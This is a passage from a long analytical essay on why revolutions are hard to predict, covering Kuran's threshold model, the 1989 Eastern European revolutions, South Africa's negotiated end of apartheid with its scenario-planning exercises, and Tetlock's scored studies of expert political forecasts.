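Before the change, an observer in either society sees one dissident and nine loyal citizens. Even a secret police force that knew every open opponent by name would have the same information about both. Average discontent is also a poor guide. If one person had a threshold of 0 and the other nine had thresholds of 20, the average would be only 18. That society would be far readier to revolt than A or B, but open opposition would still stay at 10% until a second person joined.

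Opinion polls would have helped forecasters only up to a point. Czechoslovakia's government did commission them, but Kuran notes that its official bulletin of results reminded researchers that it was meant "not even for your friends and acquaintances." He also cites surveys, published in 1983, of how people in five of these countries would vote in a free election, so private preferences could be measured to some extent. But marching, unlike voting, is public, and a forecaster would need to know how many other marchers each person was waiting for before joining. Those numbers would have to be almost exact for the people who would join earliest. Most people had never had occasion to find out their own number.

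Larger groups can be just as sensitive. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose 1978 model of crowds Kuran built on. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other people, everyone ends up joining. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the person with a threshold of 0 would act.

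But Macy and Evtushenko also found that this sensitivity to small differences depends on the unrealistic assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. When they let simulated people occasionally join too early or drop out too soon by mistake, most of the unpredictability disappeared. In Society B, for example, opposition is stuck at 20% until one person joins too early and brings it to 30%, and then others follow until it reaches at least 90%. A gap in thresholds like this one does not stop opposition for long in a large population, because somebody is always making a mistake. If real crowds behave this way, general discontent is a better guide to whether a government will eventually face an uprising than Kuran's example implies. The date would still depend on when somebody makes a mistake that sets off the others.

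The Leipzig protests in the autumn of 1989 look very much like a threshold sequence. The Monday marches grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October and nearly 500,000 on 6 November. Chazel (2003), in *De la question de l’imprévisibilité des révolutions*, reviews German studies that fitted threshold models to this growth. The models fitted well, though one of the researchers warned that this did not prove that thresholds were the cause. Emigration may have mattered too. The economist Albert Hirschman had long argued that people who leave a country weaken the protest of those who stay, and East Germany followed that pattern for decades. But in 1989 the sight of so many people leaving through Hungary brought those who wanted to stay into the streets.

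Kuran's model explains the marchers' demands less well. It treats private preferences as fixed, so a revolution only reveals what people already thought. In October the Leipzig crowds were calling for a democratic East Germany, under the slogan "We are the people." By December many were chanting "We are one people" and demanding unification with West Germany. Chazel dates the shift to late November, before the make-up of the crowds had changed much, which suggests that many of the same people had changed their minds. A forecaster who knew exactly what East Germans wanted in September could easily have misjudged the outcome of the revolution.

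### The argument over prediction

In May 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a symposium on whether social scientists can predict such events. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argued that surprises will continue because the preferences that matter stay hidden until people act. Randall Collins answered that prediction is possible with the right theory and good data, and cited his own forecast of the Soviet breakup as proof. He could reasonably claim to have predicted the breakup, but his theory dated it so loosely that he had no more reason than anyone else to expect it in 1991.

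Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, did not think revolutions share a fixed set of causes that a forecaster could check off. *Charles Tilly's Revolutionary Process Theory* describes him as looking instead for mechanisms that recur in different combinations, such as a dramatic demonstration that a formidable state is vulnerable. Poland's election and Hungary's open border both fit that description. The events of 1989 support Alejandro Portes's observation that sociologists had explained revolutions persuasively after the event but had been far less successful at predicting them.

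A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Kuran's model "permits us to predict anything and its opposite or nothing at all." If 90% of a population revolts, a follower of Kuran can say that people's thresholds for joining allowed the protest to spread, and if the protest dies out, that they did not. Since nobody can observe those thresholds separately from the outcome, no outcome could count against the theory.

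This is a fair criticism of the model as an explanation of any single revolution. But Kuran makes claims that could turn out false. One is that the dates of revolutions will keep surprising the participants, which anyone could refute by correctly publishing several dates in advance. He also claims to know which countries are at risk. In Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he agrees that structural conditions matter, because without them there is no mass of people hiding their opposition. But he thinks nobody can know which event will set them off. Dozens of people in Tunisia had set themselves on fire before the street vendor whose death began the Arab revolts.

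The list of countries at risk is very long. In *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, a Project Syndicate article on the Arab uprisings, Kuran wrote that unforeseen revolts are possible wherever repression keeps people from speaking openly, which is true of most dictatorships most of the time. In his 1989 paper, he cited Albania and North Korea as examples of very inefficient regimes that tend to survive for as long as their rulers stay united. Albania's Communists lost power in 1992, while the Kim family still rules North Korea. Both countries were highly repressive, and the theory gives no way to tell beforehand which regime would fall.

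The sociologist Jack Goldstone was more optimistic, arguing in 1995 that experts could and should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989–91 by watching three conditions: a state that is losing its resources and its ability to command obedience, elites that have turned against it and one another, and a population ready to protest. These conditions closely resemble the pressures that Turchin's group measures. Chazel accepts that a country in which all three appear has moved toward revolution but doubts that anyone could infer from them when, or whether, people will mobilize. Goldstone's conditions are a reasonable way to shorten Kuran's list, but they do not narrow down the date.

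Kurzman's *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation* (2011) raises a more radical doubt, based on the Iranian Revolution. People in a revolution act on their best guesses about what others will do, and these guesses can change quickly in ways that neither they nor observers can predict. On this view, there may be no stable thresholds to discover, and even a perfect survey taken a week before the first march would be out of date by the second. This argument seems most persuasive for the days of greatest confusion. People's willingness to take risks was probably steadier in the preceding months.

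### Whether the soldiers will shoot

On 4 June 1989, the day Poland voted, the Chinese army cleared the last protesters from Tiananmen Square in Beijing. About a million people had marched there in May, so the bandwagon that Kuran describes had already formed, and crowds had blocked the troops in the first days of martial law. The leadership brought in more units from other provinces and replaced a general who refused to lead his men against the demonstrators. Soldiers killed at least several hundred people, and some estimates run into the thousands. The protests ended within days, and the Communist Party still governs China.

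East Germans knew about the Chinese crackdown in June, which their parliament had publicly approved, and many of the people who marched in Leipzig on 9 October expected to be shot at. The authorities had some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen ready. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The acting head of the party in Leipzig telephoned Berlin for instructions, and while he waited for an answer the march went past and nobody fired. After that evening marching was clearly much less risky, and the crowds in Leipzig grew sevenfold in four weeks.

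Soldiers play only a small part in Kuran's model. The model gives some people more weight than others, and Kuran's example is that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. The lieutenant still chooses a side as everyone else does, by weighing reputation against integrity. The model does not include a government that decides whether to order soldiers to fire or a chain of command that carries out the order. A forecaster also cannot use the model to predict how shooting will change everybody else's thresholds, which may rise because protest has become more dangerous or fall because people are furious.

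Shooting demonstrators helped spread the protests in Romania, whereas in Beijing it had suppressed them. In the day-by-day account in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (Hall, 2000), the Romanian protests began in the western city of Timișoara, where members of a Hungarian Protestant congregation gathered to stop the eviction of their pastor, László Tőkés. Baptists and Pentecostals joined them, then students and other residents. On 17 December troops opened fire and killed almost a hundred people. The next day the party sent officials into the factories to say that drunken hooligans and fascists had attacked the city, and many workers learned from these speeches how serious the violence had been. Strike committees began to form that day.

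On 19 December two hundred soldiers went to a factory where most of the workers were women, to persuade them to end a strike. The women chanted that they would not work under arms, and then "Down with Ceaușescu!" Shooting in the city died away that evening, and the next day the army returned to barracks while up to 100,000 people, almost a third of the population, filled the center. Hall thinks the generals withdrew mainly to stop the army from falling apart. The crowd took the withdrawal as a sign that the army was on its side, and this belief did nearly as much damage to the regime as if it had been true.

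Ceaușescu then called a rally in Bucharest on 21 December and had it broadcast live. Viewers across the country heard part of the crowd turn on him, and the television station took almost three minutes to cut the transmission. This was about as clear an example as possible of the jump in the expected size of the opposition that the model describes. Soldiers still shot demonstrators in Bucharest and other cities that night. On the morning of the 22nd, an infantry captain pulled his armored vehicle back from a crossing on the way to the Central Committee building, and a colonel removed the vehicles surrounding the building. Demonstrators broke in, and Ceaușescu left from the roof by helicopter. According to an army officer who was inside, the secret police there were heavily armed and would have fought if Ceaușescu had stayed.

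Hall suggests applying thresholds to the soldiers as well as the crowd, since each soldier was also guessing how many others would obey. This is probably the most useful extension of Kuran's idea, but it makes forecasting harder, because the outcome in the last hours may depend on a few dozen officers, each of whom can change sides on a rumor. It also helps to explain why the killing grew worse after Ceaușescu fled. More than 900 of the roughly 1,100 deaths came after midday on 22 December, in days of gunfire and panic. Hall attributes them to a campaign by secret police loyalists, who faked attacks to seem more numerous and frighten the army back to the old regime's side. In 2018, Romanian prosecutors instead charged leaders of the government that succeeded Ceaușescu's with spreading the panic.

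Of the six countries, only Romania had large-scale killing, and a forecaster could arguably have anticipated this. In June 1989 Radio Free Europe counted thirteen independent organizations in Bulgaria and only two in Romania, neither with a publicly known leader. Reformers in the Polish and Hungarian governments had somebody to negotiate with, but in Romania there was nobody, and Hall argues that any change there was bound to be violent and chaotic. He was writing eleven years later, but the count dates from before the event and would have pointed a forecaster to the right country. The same reasoning would have overstated the danger of violence in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where organized opposition was also weak and the governments were hardline.

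Speed may have helped keep the other five peaceful. Kuran suggests that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to oust Gorbachev and order the Red Army into action. They tried to oust him in August 1991, but by then Germany had been united for ten months and the Warsaw Pact had been dissolved.

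## South Africa: the expected race war and the negotiated settlement

On 2 February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall opened, President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament that he was lifting the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the largest black resistance movement, and would free its leader, Nelson Mandela. De Klerk's National Party had governed since 1948 through apartheid, a system of laws that classified everyone by race, kept the black majority out of parliament and restricted where black people could live and work. In April 1994 adults of all races voted together for the first time, and in May Mandela became president.

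### What analysts expected

Afrikaners, white speakers of Afrikaans descended mostly from Dutch settlers, made up about 8% of the population but dominated the cabinet, the security forces and the senior civil service. According to Giliomee's *Surrender without Defeat* (1997), analysts in the 1980s commonly forecast that a low-level insurgency would, in the long run, grow into full civil war between the races. In the shorter run, most serious analysts expected the Afrikaners to take allies of other races into government and go on ruling as harshly as before. In 1988 Ken Owen, a respected liberal editor, said that, barring massive intervention from abroad, he would bet on any alliance that Afrikaners dominated: "They have the capacity to devastate the region and yet to survive."

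Both forecasts assumed that nobody could force a ruling minority out of its only homeland and that it would never leave power willingly. The historian Lewis Gann argued in 1959 that dominant minorities expect rough treatment once they lose power, and perhaps destruction if they are also rich. White South Africans had read lurid newspaper accounts of the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya and the flight of French settlers from Algeria. The novelist Alan Paton, the country's best-known liberal, believed that an Afrikaner faced with forced majority rule in a unitary state "would rather be destroyed than yield." But Paton also thought Afrikaners might one day choose to share a federal state with everyone else. He predicted, more accurately than almost anybody, that the initiative would stay with them until they gave it up.

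The military balance also suggested a long war. Guerrillas had outlasted white governments in Angola, Mozambique and Rhodesia, but Zunes (1999), in *The Role of Non-Violent Action in the Downfall of Apartheid*, lists reasons why they could not do so in South Africa. Whites were less than 5% of the population in those three countries and over 15% in South Africa, where most white families had lived for generations and had nowhere else to go. The army could mobilize nearly half a million men within hours. The countryside was mostly open savanna and desert, and the wide, straight streets of the townships where black people had to live gave fighters no cover. South African forces also raided any neighbor that sheltered guerrillas. Zunes thinks whites would probably have fought to the end against a violent liberation movement.

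Opinion surveys seemed to confirm the expectation of a race war. In 1989, a few months before de Klerk's speech, researchers asked white students how they would respond to an ANC government. Among Afrikaner students, 44% said they would resist physically and another 32% said they would emigrate, while only 10% of English-speaking white students said they would resist. In a 1986 poll, 3% of Afrikaners were willing to accept a single parliament with one vote for every person. In 1987, four-fifths of Afrikaners said that black majority rule would endanger whites' physical safety.

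Giliomee chose these analysts after the event, so they may not be typical. The forecasts for South Africa that Tetlock collected and scored are a fairer sample of expert opinion. But the analysts' reasoning was widespread and reasonable. In 1978 even Pik Botha, the foreign minister and the most reformist member of the cabinet, ruled out sharing power with black people for a hundred years.

### The pressures were real

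Whites were about a fifth of the population in the first half of the twentieth century. Their share fell to 15% by 1985, and demographers expected it to reach 11% by 2010. The actual figure that year was 9.2%, according to Kaufman's *The End of Apartheid* (2012). There were no longer enough whites to fill the skilled jobs and government posts that apartheid reserved for them, so employers broke the rules, and the state could not stop black workers from moving to the cities.

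The economy had grown by about 5% a year for half a century. Between 1975 and 1991 it grew by 1.6% a year, while the population grew by 3%, and real income per person fell by about a quarter. Foreign banks refused to renew their loans in the mid-1980s, and de Klerk later put the cost of repayment at about $1 billion a year. The United States imposed broad sanctions in 1986. Investment fell from 26% of national output in 1983 to 16% in 1991, barely more than the 14% needed to replace worn-out equipment.

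In 1984 the government gave Indians and people of mixed race their own chambers of parliament and gave the black majority nothing comparable. Township residents revolted. Kaufman puts the death toll for 1985 and 1986 at 2,000 to 3,000. Over the late 1980s, township militants killed 399 people by hanging burning tires around their necks. A nationwide state of emergency crushed the uprising, and by the end of the decade the country was fairly calm. In January 1990 the ANC's acting leader, Alfred Nzo, admitted that it could not step up its armed struggle in any meaningful way.

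In 1989, a careful observer could see all these pressures and still find no sign that the government was about to fall. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had suggested in 1981 how it might lose power anyway. He argued that revolutionary violence does not have to succeed as long as it makes the rulers quarrel over how to respond, because a divided leadership cannot use force ruthlessly.

### Talks and killing, 1990–94

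Formal negotiations began in December 1991. After his party lost by-elections to the hardline Conservative Party, de Klerk asked white voters in March 1992 whether they wanted the talks to go on, and more than two-thirds said yes. In June followers of Inkatha, a mainly Zulu movement hostile to the ANC, killed more than 40 people in the township of Boipatong, and the ANC broke off the talks. In September soldiers of the Ciskei, one of the nominally self-governing black "homelands," shot dead 28 ANC marchers at Bisho. Mandela and de Klerk signed an agreement to resume talks later that month.

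The most dangerous moment was probably April 1993, when a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, a hugely popular ANC leader. Riots broke out nationwide. Mandela went on television to ask for calm and pointed out that an Afrikaner woman had risked her life to give the information that led to the killer's arrest. The parties reached a settlement in November, and the old parliament then enacted the interim constitution that would abolish it.

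South Africa's transfer of power was certainly orderly, but the view that it was also "relatively peaceful," which Immelman (1994) expressed in *South Africa's Long March to Freedom* and which became popular worldwide, is much harder to defend. Hamber (1998), in *Who Pays for Peace?*, cites the South African Institute of Race Relations, which counted 14,807 deaths in political violence between February 1990 and April 1994, against about 5,400 in the previous five years. The monthly average rose from about 90 before the negotiations to about 290 during them. More than 800 people died in such violence in 1995, after the new government had taken office.

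Most of the killers and their victims were black. The main conflict was between supporters of the ANC and Inkatha, first in Natal province and then in the townships around Johannesburg. Hamber holds the state partly responsible, because members of its security forces armed and paid Inkatha fighters and de Klerk largely ignored it. Kaufman blames the ANC more heavily and calls Mandela's commitment to peace "equivocal at best." There is good evidence of state involvement, but the ANC was also fighting for territory, and both accounts can be largely true.

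The forecasters of race war expected whites and blacks to kill each other, and they expected far more than the nearly 15,000 deaths that occurred. In a population of 40 million, that was about 4 deaths per 10,000 people, while the rate in Yugoslavia over the same years was more than ten times as high. But anyone who forecast a peaceful transition would also have been wrong, and neither group paid much attention to what would happen among black political movements once white control weakened.

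Some whites did try to resist. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces, threatened to seize land for a separate Afrikaner state. In early 1994 a far-right militia, the AWB, drove into the homeland of Bophuthatswana to keep its ruler in power and shot at civilians. Local forces killed wounded militiamen in front of television cameras, and the far right never recovered from the humiliation. Viljoen took part in the election in exchange for a council to study his proposed state. AWB bombs killed about 20 people in the last week of the campaign, but far fewer than 44% of any group of Afrikaners took up arms.

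### Why the whites gave way

Giliomee examines four explanations for the surrender. One is that it was inevitable because pressures had made apartheid virtually impossible to maintain by late 1989. He thinks this wrongly treats the outcome as the only one possible. The state still had its army and a safe majority in parliament, and in his view the National Party could have ruled into the next century under a different leader.

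Another explanation is that prosperous whites preferred their comforts to political power. Giliomee replies that perhaps 90% of Afrikaners did not belong to this class, and that the poorest 40% of whites had lost about 40% of their income since 1975. Most Afrikaners also expected majority rule to make them poorer. In August 1992, two-thirds of whites were not at all convinced that their savings and pensions would be safe.

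He is more sympathetic to the view that Afrikaners stopped believing in apartheid. In 1986 the Dutch Reformed Church, which had given apartheid its theology, withdrew its support. The same year the Broederbond, a secret society of the Afrikaner elite, told members that excluding Black people from politics had become a threat to Afrikaner survival. But loss of belief cannot explain the timing, since Botha was ready to carry on without much of an ideology.

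The last explanation is that the National Party miscalculated. It began the talks expecting a rotating presidency and a permanent share of power, but they ended in majority rule. Giliomee combines miscalculation with the loss of belief and attributes both to the shrinking white population. His account fits the evidence best because it explains why whites who feared majority rule voted for the process that led to it. In April 1990, 63% of whites expected a good future under a government of all races, which is what they voted for, and 92% expected a bad one under an African majority government.

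Kaufman pays more attention to how leaders won over the public. He argues that people support violent policies when they feel physically threatened, and that the end of the Cold War removed much of the threat because the government had always presented the ANC as an arm of world communism. Whites were also becoming less prejudiced. In 1988, 86% of Afrikaners opposed racially mixed schools, but by July 1992 only 53% did.

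Kaufman's explanation is weakest on whites' fears for their own safety, which were rising at the same time. The share who feared for themselves or their families doubled from 24% in 1986 to 49% in April 1990. On his theory, that should have made them more willing to fight. He answers that advertisements in the 1992 referendum campaign turned fear in favor of a settlement by warning that a "No" vote would bring back sanctions, strikes and unemployment. It also helped that 69% of whites thought de Klerk sincere, compared with 15% for Mandela. This is a plausible account of the vote, but nobody looking at the figures on fear in 1989 could have known whether a later campaign would turn that fear toward a settlement or against one.

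Zunes credits the black majority with forcing the government to change course. The state was well armed but depended on black workers and customers and on foreign trade, and strikes, boycotts and sanctions targeted that dependence. The armed struggle never rose above a few attacks a month, so forecasters who had compared South Africa with Algeria or Rhodesia were watching the less important conflict. Giliomee agrees that mass protest did far more damage to the government's morale than guerrillas did, but he cites former American diplomat Chester Crocker, who thought the resistance had no hope of making the government capitulate. Both may be right, since unarmed pressure could make governing harder without making it impossible.

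This makes the survey of students less puzzling. The question did not specify how an ANC government would come to power, and most respondents probably imagined a conquest. Instead, their own president negotiated the transition step by step, and whites who disliked the result had no organization through which to oppose it. As in Kuran's model, a person who would fight alongside thousands will often stay at home if nobody else acts.

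### Botha and de Klerk

Giliomee argues that the stalemate might have gone on for years under P. W. Botha, de Klerk's predecessor, or under several of Botha's other possible successors. The best evidence is Botha's conduct under the same pressures. In August 1985, with the townships in revolt, some of his ministers proposed releasing Mandela and bringing blacks into the executive. The world expected Botha to announce major reforms in a speech in Durban. Instead he vowed not to give in to his colleagues, the liberation movement or foreign governments, as Financial Mail's *When Anglo met the ANC in Lusaka* (2022) recounts.

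Roelf Meyer, who later became the National Party's chief negotiator, disagrees about the successors. In *Internal and external pressure to negotiate in South Africa*, a 2007 interview with Conciliation Resources, he said that anyone who replaced Botha "would have done the same." Meyer had an interest in presenting the settlement he negotiated as unavoidable, but other facts support him. Government officials held nearly 50 secret meetings with Mandela before his release, many of them while Botha was president. De Klerk won the party leadership in February 1989 by only eight votes, and his opponent, Barend du Plessis, was the finance minister and knew what the foreign debt was costing.

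De Klerk's record would also have led a forecaster to expect little change. He had opposed reforms to apartheid until 1987, and in 1986 he told a cabinet committee that any good government needed someone with the power and authority of a P. W. Botha. His reputation as a conservative later helped him, because the party's right wing did not believe that he would betray it. Du Plessis might well have wanted the same settlement but failed to win the party's support for it.

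Botha's departure seems to have mattered more than the choice of de Klerk. Botha gave up the party leadership after a stroke in early 1989, and in August a clash with his cabinet forced him out of the presidency. He was 73, so some successor would have faced the same pressures within a few years. The stroke, which no analysis of demography or debt could have predicted, greatly affected the timing. De Klerk shaped the character of the transition. He legalized the ANC without conditions and moved quickly, and in 1992 he made concessions when a harder politician might have waited. Giliomee thinks the National Party lost its share of power because of those concessions.

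### The high road and the low road

While analysts abroad were forecasting war, the South African mining company Anglo American was trying scenario planning. Its group made up about 54% of the value of the Johannesburg stock exchange. The company had lost faith in its forecasts of metal prices and turned to Pierre Wack, who had developed the method at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Clem Sunter, an Anglo American executive, led the work. Ilbury's *Beyond the State* gives the fullest account, though Ilbury is hardly neutral, having co-written another book with Sunter.

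Sunter's team began with the "rules of the game", the conditions they expected to hold whatever happened. The government would keep its military superiority, urban violence would gradually rise, the legal structure of apartheid would go because an industrial economy could not work with it, and no government could satisfy foreign demands for quick surrender. They then listed the main uncertainties, which were the strategies of those in and out of power, economic policy, and relations with the rest of the world. From these they derived two routes. On the high road, the parties negotiated, sanctions stayed light, and power moved away from the center. On the low road, the government co-opted a few allies and tightened its control until confrontation turned South Africa into a fortress and finally a wasteland.

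Sunter's team gave neither road a probability, so the exercise is hard to score as a forecast. South Africa broadly took the high road, but the new state was fairly centralized. The team had imagined growth of up to 10% a year, while the economy grew by about 3% a year in the decade after 1994.

Sunter first presented the scenarios publicly in June 1986, at a conference hosted by Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the leader of Inkatha. He then gave about 230 talks to between 25,000 and 30,000 people, and the book sold over 80,000 copies. His audiences included the Broederbond and, in November 1986, Botha and his cabinet. Mandela discussed the scenarios with him over lunch in prison.

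The evidence that the scenarios changed minds comes mostly from people who were present. Meyer said in 2007 that they had "a major impact" on members of the government, including de Klerk, and he later told Ilbury that they were among the most important influences on his own change of view. De Klerk was less emphatic. In a 2004 speech he called the scenarios fascinating but used them to illustrate how hard prediction is, remarking that few people had foreseen the changes in South Africa. Botha heard the presentation and changed nothing of importance in his remaining three years in office. The Broederbond warned about the danger of excluding black people at about the time of Sunter's first public talk, so the idea was already spreading among the elite. Sunter said that the exercise did not trigger the transition. He probably gave officials who already had doubts an acceptable way to talk about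 them.

### Mont Fleur

Pieter le Roux of the University of the Western Cape organized a second exercise during the negotiations. He brought together about twenty people from across the political spectrum, including ANC economists, trade unionists and businessmen, for three workshops at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town. Adam Kahane, who came from Shell, led the discussions. Reos Partners, the consultancy he later helped to found, summarizes the four scenarios for 1992 to 2002. In Ostrich, the white government refuses to settle. In Lame Duck, a settlement leads to a slow and indecisive transition. In Icarus, a new government takes power quickly, spends more than the country can afford and wrecks the economy. In Flight of the Flamingos, policy is sustainable and the whole country gradually prospers.

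The group published its scenarios in the summer of 1992, when the main talks had broken down. The Icarus scenario was probably the most important to the people involved, because it was a warning to the ANC about mistakes it was likely to make. Two participants, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later ran the finance ministry and the central bank. From 1996 the ANC government held down spending, and the Daily Maverick credits the Flamingos scenario with foreseeing this "with some accuracy." But unemployment rose sharply in the same years, which was not part of the Flamingos scenario.

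Manuel and Mboweni helped write the scenario and then helped make the policy, so the match between the two is weak evidence of foresight. It is slightly better evidence of influence, but the ANC had other reasons for caution. The Soviet model had collapsed, the new government inherited heavy debts, and Hamber describes strong pressure from Western governments and business to adopt free-market policies. The ANC might have governed similarly without the Mont Fleur exercise.

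### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of civil war can change the behavior of the people who would fight in the war, so a forecaster has to allow for the effect of publishing the forecast.

Suppose the chance of civil war is 60% if nobody forecasts one, and each percentage point of a published and believed forecast lowers the real chance by half a point because leaders become more willing to negotiate. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the real chance falls to 30%, and the forecast looks much too high. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is 40%, because 60 − ½ × 40 = 40.

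A forecast can also make war more likely. Suppose that the chance of war without a forecast is 20%, and that each percentage point in a published forecast raises it by half a point, because people buy guns and strike first. Publishing a forecast of 20% then raises the real chance to 30%, and the only forecast that stays accurate once published is again 40%. A correct published forecast of 40% therefore does not show whether publication made war more or less likely.

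In South Africa, fear of catastrophe helped to justify harsh security laws, and some whites on the far right stockpiled weapons for a race war they thought inevitable. The same fear also gave officials a reason to negotiate. Mike Louw, a senior intelligence officer who later headed the National Intelligence Service, recalled concluding in the late 1980s that "a long, bloody struggle lay ahead" and that the government should negotiate as soon as possible. De Klerk told his followers that white Rhodesians had waited too long to settle, and that they themselves should do so while they still held the stronger position. These statements are better evidence that a forecast changed the outcome than anything about Sunter's lectures, because they show people in power acting on the expectation of war.

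So people's belief in a coming race war may have helped prevent it. But many forecasters had also said that Afrikaners would fight even in a hopeless position, and they were wrong about the people as well as the outcome. Anyone whose forecast fails can claim that the warning worked, but this is credible only when there is evidence, as there is here, that the warning led decision-makers to change course.

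A false forecast also seems to have helped bring about the settlement. In 1993 de Klerk was still convinced that his party would "have its hands on the tiller for many years to come," and expected it to win 30 to 35% of the vote. It won 20%, while the ANC won 62%, and it left the government in 1996. If the party's leaders had foreseen those results in 1990, they might never have opened the talks.

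## Scored forecasts by political experts

Experts can look good or bad depending on which of their forecasts a writer picks. Giliomee already knew the outcome in South Africa when he chose which analysts to discuss, and readers remember Amalrik because he turned out to be half right. A fairer test is to ask many experts the same questions in advance, record their probabilities and score every answer. Philip Tetlock began doing this in the mid-1980s, shortly before Gorbachev came to power.

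Tetlock started with specialists on the Soviet Union. In the interview *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that American liberals feared President Reagan would drive the Soviet leaders back toward Stalinism. Conservatives thought the West could contain the Soviet system but that the system would never change. Neither side expected Gorbachev's reforms. Afterward conservatives said that Reagan had forced them on Moscow, and liberals said that the crumbling economy would have produced them anyway. Each side could now explain the reforms by a driver it had not used to forecast them.

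### Twenty years of three-way questions

Tetlock published his main results in 2005 in the book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that he recruited 284 people whose work involved commenting or advising on politics and economics, and that by 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts. A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. Jason Collins's blog post *Expert Political judgment* gives the examples of whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Most forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead, and the experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives a total of only about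 28,000 predictions, probably because it counts each question once instead of counting all three probabilities.

Tetlock wanted so many forecasts because a forecaster can always plead special circumstances in a single case. His example in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. When the weapons of mass destruction did not turn up, some supporters of the war asked for more time, and others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the safer mistake. Tetlock expected such circumstances to cancel out over thousands of questions.

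Philip Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events that a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to those that do not. Someone who gives every outcome its long-run average frequency is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one case from another.

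The experts did poorly on both. On average they barely beat a forecaster who gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance, and Tetlock says that events they called 85% likely happened roughly 65 or 70% of the time. They beat Berkeley undergraduates, but specialists did no better than well-informed people from other fields, and simple statistical rules did better than either. Tetlock and colleagues report that experts had trouble beating a plain extrapolation of past frequencies on leaders losing office, policy changes and economic indicators. Tetlock rejects the broader summary, often given by journalists, that experts lost to chimpanzees throwing darts.

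LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and that specialists did this more than the others. This can be consistent with 1989, when hardly anyone expected the change that came. Someone who studies driving forces sees pressure building in many countries at once, and in most of them no upheaval follows within five years. Such a person can expect too many upheavals overall and still give too little chance to the one that occurs.

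The experts' accuracy varied mainly with how they thought. Tetlock borrowed labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling experts hedgehogs if they applied one big idea to everything and foxes if they drew on many sources and doubted grand theories. Foxes forecast better, whatever their politics, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty.

Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of their own account of a country. Under that account the government has an 80% chance of surviving, and under a rival account it has a 20% chance. If the government falls, the expert's confidence in their own account should drop to 50% under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Tetlock found that foxes moved about 59% of the way to the Bayesian figure, which here would leave them 62% sure. Hedgehogs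 moved 19% of the way and would still be 74% sure. When a forecast came true, hedgehogs moved 80% of the way and foxes 60%, about as far as foxes moved after a failure.

### How experts explained their misses

Tetlock's 1998 paper *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* examined what experts say after events have gone against them. Its second study returned to experts who had forecast the future of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada, many of them wrongly. In a 1999 paper on these and several other forecasts, Tetlock reported that nearly half the experts had expected the Soviet Communist Party to be firmly in power in 1993, neofascism to prevail in Pretoria by 1994 and Canada to have broken up by 1997. Forecasts made with at least 80% confidence came true only 45% of the time.

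Few of the experts who were wrong concluded that they had misunderstood the country. The later book lists seven ways they defended their views, such as blaming an outside shock or saying that politics is hopelessly unpredictable. Two of these defenses matter most for forecasts of transitions. "Off on timing" is the claim that the forecast event is still coming, and "almost right" is the claim that it nearly happened.

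The 1998 paper found that experts readily accepted claims of a near miss when these excused a failed forecast. Experts who preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions did so most. In the paper's first study, the same kind of expert had rejected near misses that threatened their view of the past, such as the idea that a small accident could have changed the course of the Cold War. The paper's subtitle, "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right," describes this double standard from the experts' point of view.

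### When the excuse is a good one

Both defenses can be true. "Off on timing" is a fair excuse when an event comes a little late, but it weakens with time, and the original forecast determines how fast. An expert who gives an 80% chance to a regime's collapse within five years is implying about a 28% chance of collapse each year. At that rate, the regime has only a 4% chance of lasting ten years and less than a 1% chance of lasting fifteen. If it is still there after fifteen years, the expert should admit that the yearly chance of collapse was lower than they thought.

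The "off on timing" defense also applies only to errors in the date. Amalrik could have used it to explain the six years between his latest date and the Soviet collapse, but not his forecast of a war with China. The defense is even weaker for an expert who said in 1988 that the Communist Party would still rule in 1993 and who now points to authoritarian government in Russia under Vladimir Putin, because that is a different event from the one the question asked about.

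A forecaster's claim to have been almost right is weaker the more of history would have to change to make the forecast come true. In Quebec's referendum of October 1995, the separatists lost by about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million. An expert who had given the breakup of Canada an even chance could fairly say the result did little to discredit the forecast, although a Yes vote would only have opened negotiations over secession. Experts who expected the Soviet Communist Party to hold on to power have a weaker claim. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, but to keep the party in power they would have had to do three things, each possible on its own: arrest Yeltsin, find troops willing to fire on crowds, and then win back republics that were already leaving.

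It also helps to ask whether something else would soon have had the same effect. In *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, on the blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that events shocking enough to start a major war are very rare, so removing one might have prevented the war. He argues similarly that no other party seriously considered a coup like Lenin's in 1917. Botha's stroke in 1989 is the opposite case. Any successor would soon have faced the same pressures, so the stroke is a weak excuse for an expert who had expected white rule to last.

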